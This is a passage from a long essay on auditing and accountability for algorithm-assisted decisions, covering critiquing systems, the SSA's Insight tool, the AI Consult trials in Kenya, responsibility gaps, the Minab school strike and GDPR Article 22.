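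Farias and Moratori accept that outcomes can help to calibrate a model, but elsewhere they say that nobody can validate the norms by performance. They also call it a category error to compare an auditing system with a predictive one by how accurately each classifies outcomes. An organisation could easily use such statements as an excuse not to test its system. It can run a test without grading individual decisions, by giving the audit to a random half of its caseworkers and comparing how many of each half's decisions a tribunal later overturns.

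### Computer critics and noise audits

The idea of having a computer comment on a person's plan dates from around the early 1980s, when Perry Miller developed ATTENDING. An anaesthetist entered a patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the proposed anaesthetic, and the program wrote a critique discussing the plan's risks and possible alternatives. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes such programs as a complement to expert systems, which work out their own solutions.

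*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, explains why a critic can be useful even with incomplete knowledge. An expert system needs enough knowledge to solve the whole problem, and its user must accept or reject a solution they had no part in making. A critic can check for a few known mistakes and leave the rest to the user. The claims office could start by checking only the fourteen-day rule and have a useful system long before anyone had written down how to judge hardship, but the absence of a flag would mean only that the caseworker had kept that one rule.

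In 1999, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a critic with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood, which matters for safe transfusions. Staff who received the critiques made fewer wrong identifications than those who used the software without them. This is encouraging, but many decisions in a benefits office, unlike antibody identification, have no right answer that an expert can check.

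In a noise audit, several people judge the same cases independently and the organisation measures how much their answers vary, which it can do even when nobody agrees on the right answer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a noise audit at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

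A noise audit requires no norm, so it can't show which underwriter was right, and it would miss an error that all of them shared. But it can find a problem that a decision audit misses. If the rules allow a caseworker to grant or refuse a late claim, a decision audit will pass both answers, even if the result depends entirely on which caseworker handles the claim. An office that finds a lot of noise probably needs to write a clearer norm before it buys software to enforce one.

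### Insight at the US Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, followed roughly this order. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff in the agency's appeals office mapped the steps leading to about 2,000 types of decision and made hundreds of changes to procedural guidance. It reports that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable decision. Reminders are well suited to such errors because the person already accepts the rule.

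The agency then built Insight, which reads the text of a decision and checks it for roughly 30 quality issues, mainly contradictions within the decision and departures from policy. Lawyers and judges can use it to check drafts, and appeals analysts can use it to examine decisions already issued. The federal data catalogue updated its entry for the tool, *INSIGHT*, in March 2025, which suggests it was still in use.

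The best figures come from *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases during the first five months when all appeals analysts could use Insight.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
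| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. But they chose when to use it, and careful analysts may have chosen it more often, so these differences could exaggerate its effect. The people who sent cases back also had access to Insight and used it about a quarter of the time. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect only that both sides were checking for the same things.

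A second study found that two of the flags were correct more than 86% of the time. This is a good result, but up to about one in seven of these flags could still be a false alarm.

The agency also hoped that checking drafts would lead the appeals office to return fewer cases to judges. The inspectors couldn't tell whether it had, because the agency had recorded too little data during the rollout. The appeals office had stopped tracking the tool's performance after five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work. An office that wants to know whether an audit works should budget for measuring it before the software arrives.

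The hearings office required its decision writers to use Insight only for decisions wholly in the claimant's favour. A check that covers only grants can't catch a wrongful refusal, and it may make granting a claim feel like the riskier choice, so the claims office should audit refusals as well as grants.

### AI Consult in Kenya

More rigorous evidence exists for AI Consult, a medical system used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients there. The officer makes every decision, but as they type, a language model compares their notes with clinical guidelines. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell they can ignore, or a red alert they must acknowledge before continuing.

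*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given an AI decision support tool to about half the clinicians at random. Doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

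The doctors rated written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the language model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial, run from April to July 2025 and published in 2026, used patients' health as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible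 with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure, and a large benefit is unlikely.

A panel of experts did judge decisions to be better with the tool. Among 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Few patients got worse in either group, so any effect of better decisions on their health would have been hard to detect. An audit can thus bring people's decisions closer to the norm without measurably benefiting anyone, at least within two weeks. Farias and Moratori would count the closer match as success, but a clinic deciding whether to pay for the tool should also consider whether patients benefit.

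An average can also obscure the rare cases in which a system catches an important mistake. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A clinic can't judge from one case how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

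### Advice before a decision and review after it

Farias and Moratori treat live advice and later review as the same procedure applied to different data, but the two affect the person differently, even if the calculation is the same.

| When the system responds | What the office gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person decides | It can prevent a mistake | The person may adopt the system's answer without thinking |
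| After the person records a decision, but before it takes effect | It can prevent a mistake and keep a record of the person's own judgement | The person may already have told the applicant the answer |
| After the decision takes effect | It can find patterns, improve training and correct the norms | The applicant gets no help unless someone reopens the case |

In the strict sense, a system audits a decision only if the person has already made it, because advice given before then is a recommendation. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the best default seems to be checking the recorded decision before it takes effect.

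Penda found that the time for correcting a decision can be short. Its developers first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the check so that it runs when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Similarly, the claims office would run the audit when the caseworker enters a decision and hold the letter until they have dealt with any flag.

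The office should store both the first decision and the final one. Korom and colleagues could do this because the tool logged its alerts throughout each visit. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out, although they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. With only the final notes, Penda couldn't have separated what clinicians had learned from what they corrected when prompted.

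Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. The claims office could do the same for a month before showing anyone a flag. It would learn how often the flags are wrong and have a baseline for measuring later changes. It would also need a plan for serious cases, because it would be collecting warnings that no caseworker could see.

### Whether the person keeps their authority

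Irandoust argues that critiquing systems leave control with the user, who proposes the solution and decides what to do about the critique. This is plausible, because someone who has already worked through a case has their own reasons to weigh against the system's. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial do seem to have felt free to disagree. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought most of the clinicians' responses were unjustified.

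Farias and Moratori offer weaker evidence. They applied the system to old match data, so Brazil's coach never saw its advice and could not have overridden it. They still say that he "overrode" the system by keeping Fagner on, and that this shows authority remained with the expert.

The contestability axiom also pressures people to accept the system's answer, because they must document their reasons only if they reject it. An office that requires written reasons only for overrides creates the same pressure.

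Performance measures can make this pressure much stronger. Suppose the system flags 100 decisions, of which 70 are wrong. A caseworker who reverses all 100 corrects 70 errors but also overturns 30 correct decisions, and has no unresolved flags. A better caseworker reverses only the 70 wrong decisions and leaves 30 flags unresolved. If the manager ranks staff by how few unresolved flags they have, the better caseworker ranks below the first.

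Penda used a measure of this kind, telling each clinician what share of their visits ended with a red alert still in place and how they ranked among their colleagues. That share fell from 35–40% to about 20%. But Korom and colleagues found that doctors saw a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the last diagnosis alert was red, and no serious error in the rest.

The ranking may still have done more good than harm. Once Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda had also made the tool faster by then, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the coaching and ranking. In the later trial, clinicians had no added incentives to comply.

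Comparisons with colleagues could influence judges too. Gaffin's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* summarises research on US disability appeals between 2008 and 2014, when the approval rate fell from over 70% to around 50%. During this period, the agency introduced software that let judges compare their decisions with those of their peers. Turnover among judges and new training explain about a third of the fall. The summary doesn't estimate the software's effect separately, so the rest of the fall should not be attributed to it. Still, an agency that shows people how they compare with their peers ought to check whether its decisions shift in one direction.

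On balance, a decision audit protects a person's authority better than a recommendation does, provided that disagreeing with the system is about as easy as agreeing. The claims office could ask caseworkers for a one-line reason whether they change a flagged decision or keep it. It could also judge staff by having experts review a sample of their decisions, as it would for overrides, instead of counting the flags they clear.

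### Who answers for the norms

Whoever writes the norms gains much of the power that the individual decision-maker loses. At Penda, the clinical quality team decided that missing vital signs, such as temperature, should always trigger a red alert. It chose a more lenient standard for gaps in a patient's history, because meeting a strict one would have changed clinicians' work too much. These choices were sensible, but they determined which omissions would count as serious across thousands of visits.

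Some of the standards applied at Penda had no identifiable author. The clinic wrote the instructions and summarised the guidelines, but a language model applied them, and its training also affected what it flagged. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely. A new version of the model could change the standards even if nobody at the clinic edited the instructions or summaries, so a clinic should rerun a set of old cases before it switches.

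The Social Security Administration's appeals office had not asked the agency's policy department whether Insight's flags correctly reflected policy. The inspectors recommended that the office ask, and the agency agreed. Until it did, people could correct decisions to fit an interpretation that the policy department had never reviewed.

Farias and Moratori acknowledge that different norms would produce different audits, and they consider it an advantage that people can see the norms and argue about them. This is an advantage only if somebody has to consider those arguments. Each norm should have a named owner who must explain it to staff and to an outside body such as a tribunal, and who must review it when many people dispute the same flag. The office also needs to keep old versions of the norms so that it can audit each decision by the rules in force when it was made.

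Suppose the applicant who was in hospital appeals, and the tribunal asks why the office refused a late claim without first asking for the reason. The caseworker can answer that the rules required it, and the audit will confirm this. The tribunal then needs to question the person who approved the rule, and a dated record of the norms would show who that was.

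## Working out who answers for a recommended decision

When a caseworker refuses a claim without a system's recommendation, a tribunal knows whom to question first. A recommendation involves more people in the decision, including those who supplied the data, built the model, chose its objective and set the caseworker's targets. Asking all of them "who is responsible?" rarely gets a useful answer. Bovens's definition of accountability suggests narrower questions: who must explain, to whom, about what, and with what consequence.

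### The questions in order

Here is how an office might answer them for one refusal that a system recommended and a caseworker approved.

| Who must explain | To whom | About what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office | The applicant, then a tribunal | Why it refused this claim | The tribunal reverses the refusal |
| The caseworker | A team leader | Whether they read the file, and why they agreed | Retraining or a warning |
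| The model builder | The office | How they tested the model, and on whom | Repairs or a lost contract |
| The head of the office | A parliamentary committee | Why the office adopted the system and kept it | Public criticism or dismissal |

Many disputes come from asking people about parts of a decision they didn't handle. A caseworker can't tell a tribunal how the builder tested the model, and a builder who never saw the file can't explain why the office overlooked a letter in it. If the tribunal asks only who made the decision, it will get the caseworker's name and learn nothing about the model.

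People can also answer for a decision in different ways. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a justification, which denies that anything was wrong, from an excuse, which admits a fault but gives a reason not to blame the person. Someone can also reply that the harm fell outside their role, or that their action didn't cause it. If none of these applies, they can acknowledge the harm or apologise.

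On this account, a person is answerable if somebody is entitled to demand their reasons, and blameworthy only if those reasons are inadequate. Even if nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its score, the applicant is still entitled to ask and the office still owes them a reply.

### When it is fair to blame the person who decided

Philosophers usually ask whether the person knew enough and had enough control, and many also ask whether the person had a real alternative. All three conditions are complicated in an office.

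Ignorance excuses people only if nobody could reasonably have expected them to know better. A caseworker can plead ignorance of a payslip if their login didn't give them access to it, but not if it was in the file and they didn't open it. Control also depends on having the information, time and support to challenge the system, as FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues.

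Whether responsibility requires an alternative is more controversial. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise, as long as that isn't why they did it. For example, a caseworker might approve a refusal without reading the file, unaware that a supervisor was reversing every override that day. The caseworker couldn't have prevented the refusal, but that isn't why they approved it. It seems fair to blame them for not reading the file, but much less fair to blame them for the applicant's loss.

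A person also needs to know what the decision is supposed to achieve. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who sets goals and chooses the algorithm, from a practical decision-maker, who makes the final choice in each case. Its example is an employment service that decides which jobseekers to train. An adviser might be able to predict perfectly who would find work and still not know whether the service wanted only the highest employment rate or also wanted to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications. An adviser who hasn't been told the service's goals can't fairly be held responsible for missing them.

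Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a strategic decision-maker, here the official who chooses the algorithm, can choose the wrong one by ignoring how staff will change its recommendations, even if staff may change only a limited share. Suppose that in 1,000 claims, system A wrongly refuses 60 people and system B wrongly refuses 80. Caseworkers correct 50 of B's errors, because they involve missing papers, but only 10 of A's, which lie deep in the income calculations. That leaves 50 wrongful refusals under A and 30 under B. An official who picked A based on the builder's test results should answer for not testing both systems with caseworkers.

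### How responsibility gets lost or misplaced

Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Investigators found faults in the software, the safety design and the response to early reports, so no single mistake explained the deaths and injuries.

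| Barrier | What happens | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody seems to have done it | The builder, the manager and the caseworker each point to the others |
| Bugs | People treat software errors as unavoidable | "Every system makes mistakes" |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop asking | "The system refused you" |
| Ownership without liability | Companies keep their rights in software but disclaim the harm it does | The supplier's contract excludes wrongful refusals |

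In every row, somebody could still answer if a forum pressed them. Nissenbaum accordingly recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability for software producers, under which they would have to compensate people without proof of fault.

Andreas Matthias made a more pessimistic argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning during use, they may both be unable to predict its behaviour, and then they don't have enough control to deserve blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility won't cover all the harm they cause.

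Matthias infers too quickly that people who can't predict a particular error can't foresee errors of that kind. The owner of an untrained dog can't know which visitor it will bite, but can foresee a bite. Likewise, the claims office can't tell in advance which applicant its model will misjudge, but it can measure how often the model is wrong and decide whether to use it. And if the model changes only when somebody approves a new version, that person can answer for the approval. Matthias's argument works best for a kind of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, which is probably much rarer than the kind a test could reveal.

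Some responsibility gaps have little to do with blame. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) summarises a division of these gaps into four kinds. In the claims office, a gap in culpability could mean that nobody deserves blame, a gap in moral accountability that nobody can give the applicant reasons, a gap in public accountability that no official can explain the system to the public, and a gap in active responsibility that nobody realised that preventing the error was their job. An office can close the last gap by giving someone that job.

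Mao and colleagues also think that at least one person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the results. Offices often separate the two, as when only the caseworker can stop a letter and only the builder understands the model. The office therefore needs someone who can suspend the system and see the evidence about how it performs.

In other cases people find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and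 the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming "pilot error" draws attention away from the people who designed a system that handed control, at such a moment, to pilots with little recent practice in flying by hand.

To avoid creating a crumple zone, a manager could look at how the caseworker's colleagues handled similar files. If everyone approves recommendations in ninety seconds, and only the caseworker whose applicant lost their home gets a warning, the office is punishing that caseworker for bad luck without changing how everyone reviews recommendations.

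### Attempts to keep somebody answerable

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) responded to the gap with a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

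An office can test tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter, such as by adding an eviction notice to a file. If the recommendation stays the same, the system isn't tracking that reason. Baum and colleagues add that a system can respond well to immediate reasons and still miss more distant ones, such as plans and values. A benefits model might react correctly to every change in income but do nothing to prevent homelessness, which is the purpose of the payment. The theory doesn't settle whose reasons count when the finance department and the applicants disagree, so the office has to decide that openly.

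Baum and colleagues propose attaching responsibility to roles. In their view, a person who directs AI agents by setting goals and limits in advance and inspecting the results takes on a duty to guard against certain harms. That person must answer for any such harm that occurs, even if they were careful and couldn't have foreseen it. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can't answer for a harm unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the opportunity came earlier, when the person could take precautions. On their view, a policy head who set sensible limits and checked the results every month would owe an explanation for a wrongful refusal of a kind nobody had seen before, but wouldn't deserve blame. The policy head could be blamed if they had set the limits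 carelessly or skipped the checks. If the limits were sound but the software didn't keep to them, its provider would have to answer.

This is a good reason to assign the duty to explain before anything goes wrong. But the duty guarantees only an explanation, and leaves open who should compensate the applicant. Baum and colleagues exclude cases where several people share oversight or where the party in charge is an institution, and both are true of the claims office. The office can still borrow the idea by writing down what each post must guard against, though it will have to work out how to divide the responsibilities itself. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that records of goals and inspections can end up being kept only for show.

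On another view, a person who accepts a recommendation without using judgement passes responsibility to whoever answers for the recommendation. Bellenguez and colleagues come close to this when they say that effective tools shift part of the decision-maker's responsibility to the analyst who builds them. This view is convincing for a clerk who must send whatever letter the system proposes, but it would reward carelessness in an overseer with time and authority. A caseworker who read the file and made an honest mistake would answer for it, while a colleague who approved everything unread would not.

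The better conclusion is that the recommender becomes answerable and the overseer remains so. Baum and colleagues argue that giving one person more responsibility doesn't leave less for others. The builder can be fully answerable for a bad recommendation, and the caseworker can be fully answerable for not checking it. If the supplier's contract disclaims all responsibility, there may be nobody to take it when a caseworker tries to pass it on.

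### What accountability does to people's work

Making people justify their work can reduce automation bias, depending on what they must justify. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Students who had to answer for other parts of the task, such as their speed, didn't show the same benefit. Questioning claims staff only about their backlog therefore probably won't make them check more carefully.

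In an earlier, less encouraging experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people already, so the study doesn't show that an employer could produce the same effect by making staff feel accountable.

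Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think most self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions, and people should not know its views in advance. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it. If they learn only after a decision that they must explain it, they tend to defend what they have done.

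Judging people by outcomes can make this defensiveness worse, for instance by encouraging them to keep investing in a failing project to prove that they were right to start it. People judged by process are more likely to weigh the evidence evenly. But if a team leader judges process by counting completed boxes, caseworkers will focus on completing boxes. It would be better to tell caseworkers in advance that someone will discuss a random sample of their files with them, including approvals, without revealing which answer the team leader prefers.

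### Mock jurors and the safest choice

People usually judge a doctor's use of AI only after a patient has been harmed. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the system recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected advice to give non-standard care, and gave standard care instead, did not get a similar reduction in risk.

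Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer had met the duty of care. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The figures for lung cancer were about 79% and 64%. Participants were generally more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

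The participants read short descriptions online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, and many real claims settle before trial, so the percentages are poor forecasts of verdicts. But the radiology study does suggest that radiologists have an incentive not to overrule the AI, because a jury may hear about a correct alarm they dismissed but won't hear about the false alarms they were right to dismiss.

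We can calculate how such an incentive would affect a caseworker. Let *q* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *B* the personal cost of overriding a right recommendation, and *b* the personal cost of accepting a wrong one. Overriding is safer for the caseworker only if

*q* · *B* < (1 − *q*) · *b*, or equivalently *q* < *b*/(*B* + *b*).

If the office punishes wrong overrides four times as heavily as wrong approvals, a caseworker does better personally by overriding only when *q* is below 0.2. A caseworker who is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong therefore still does better by accepting it. Over 100 such files, accepting the recommendations produces 70 errors, while overriding them would produce 30. The office can remove the incentive by treating the two mistakes alike, which means it has to look for wrong approvals.

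### Dividing up one wrongful refusal

An applicant to the claims office has just lost a job and received a one-off redundancy payment. A payroll company's data adds this payment to ordinary wages, so the applicant's income looks too high. The model estimates a 60% chance that the applicant is eligible. The office counts a wrong payment as three times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the system recommends granting a claim only when the chance of eligibility is above 75%. It therefore recommends refusing this one.

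The caseworker finds the redundancy letter in the file and thinks the recommendation to refuse is wrong. The income figure included the redundancy payment, and without that payment the model would have given a 90% chance. But the manager caps overrides at 3% and the caseworker has none left, so the refusal goes out.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Would that have prevented the refusal? |
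|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The income figure includes one-off payments, as its documentation states | Could have listed those payments separately | Yes, if the builder had then left them out: 90% is above 75% |
| Model builder | Had the documentation, but never tested the model on people who had just lost a job | Could have corrected the figure or warned the office | Yes, by correcting the figure |
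| Objective-setter | The weighting would refuse many eligible people | Could have weighted the two errors equally | Yes: 60% is above 50% |
| Manager | A recent sample found 10% of recommendations wrong | Could have lifted the cap | Yes: the caseworker wanted to override |
| Caseworker | The letter showed that the income figure was misleading | Could only have reported the problem | Only if somebody had acted in time |

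Several people could have prevented the refusal, so causation alone can't determine who should answer for it. That also depends on what each person knew and what their job required.

The data supplier has a reasonable justification because it described the figure accurately and didn't choose how the office would use it. It answers to the builder for the documentation and little else. If it had concealed the one-off payments, it would be among the most blameworthy parties.

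The builder answers to the office for misusing the figure and leaving out the test. Ignorance is a weak excuse, because people who have just lost a job are an obvious group to test in a system for hardship payments.

The objective-setter answers for the weighting, perhaps to a parliamentary committee. Of every 100 applicants to whom the model correctly gives a 60% chance of being eligible, the weighting leads the office to refuse 60 who are eligible. The objective-setter might be able to justify these refusals, for example if legislators had ordered the office to reduce overpayments, but can't call them accidents.

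The manager is the most responsible, because they knew the error rate and could have lifted the cap that was bound to leave most of the errors uncorrected.

The caseworker must explain the approval but has a good excuse for it, and answers mainly for whether they reported the problem. If the office let staff refer doubtful files to a supervisor without using up an override, a caseworker who didn't bother to do so would share the blame for the refusal. A caseworker who never opened the letter would be like the person in Frankfurt's example, at fault for not reading the file even though the cap would have blocked the override anyway.

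The applicant shouldn't have to investigate any of this. The office made the decision in its own name, so it should explain the refusal, correct it and pay what it owes, then question the others. Its duty to the applicant doesn't depend on finding a guilty employee. (Whether a court would treat the caseworker's approval as a real decision is a separate legal question.)

### The Minab school strike

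On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. Senior US figures say people made the targeting decisions, but the public record doesn't settle who should answer for this strike.

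The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a US missile that Iran does not have. But in July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame. President Trump told reporters that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

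Most of the explanation for the mistake comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's inquiry, as relayed in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, all apparently confident in the old classification. Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

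The role of AI is in dispute. The military used Maven, a system made by Palantir, to combine intelligence and prioritise targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. But according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude does not directly create targets, and officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg's sources later said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

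Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* that he believed "it was a human that decided" in this case, with help from AI. Even if both are right, neither statement identifies who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they had. Whoever approved it might have an excuse if they received a wrong classification and had no reason to doubt it. An inquiry would then have to ask who failed to update the database, who cut the civilian-harm team, and who set a timetable that left so little time for checking.

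If the anonymous accounts are accurate, this looks much more like Nissenbaum's problem of many hands than Matthias's gap. The error was discoverable, since NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images showed a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. In that case, staff thought the software was checking the intelligence, the company thought this was the military's job, and nobody had clearly been given the job. Palantir has since added tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to Bloomberg's source. Blaming only the last person to approve the strike would risk creating a moral crumple zone.

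Several bodies have asked for an explanation, but none has obtained a full public one. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported later that month that they were still waiting. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but its report isn't binding. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that Central Command had received the investigation's findings in April and needed more time because the failures went back years. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November.

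## Legal tests for whether a person really decided

If a caseworker approves a refusal without opening the file, a court may find that software made the decision. An organisation that has a person review a system's output before it affects the public therefore has to ask whether that person really decided, and whether their review was good enough. It then has to work out what it must explain to the people affected and who is liable for an unlawful decision.

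### Whether a person decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. It applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing someone a hardship payment has such effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains that the EU Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

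In *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process so that the decision would no longer count as "solely" automated. A loan applicant who had been refused because of a poor credit score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

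The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also worried about a gap in protection. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* points out that if only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its logic, and the bank couldn't have done so.

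The Court accepted the German court's description of the lender's reliance on the score, and didn't say how to measure that reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 97 of them without seeing the score, the score makes very little difference. If they would have refused only 60, the score accounts for 38 refusals. The bank refuses low scorers "in almost all cases" under both assumptions, but it clearly draws strongly on the score only under the second.

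A finding that nobody decided can also hurt the person affected. The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a man who received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The man therefore couldn't hold the tax office to it.

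### Whether the review was adequate

European data protection regulators said in joint 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have applied a similar standard to Uber, which deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that at least two employees had to agree to each deactivation, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed in 2023, finding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established how qualified the reviewers were, and nobody had heard the drivers' side in person. A company therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers do, even if two of them must agree.

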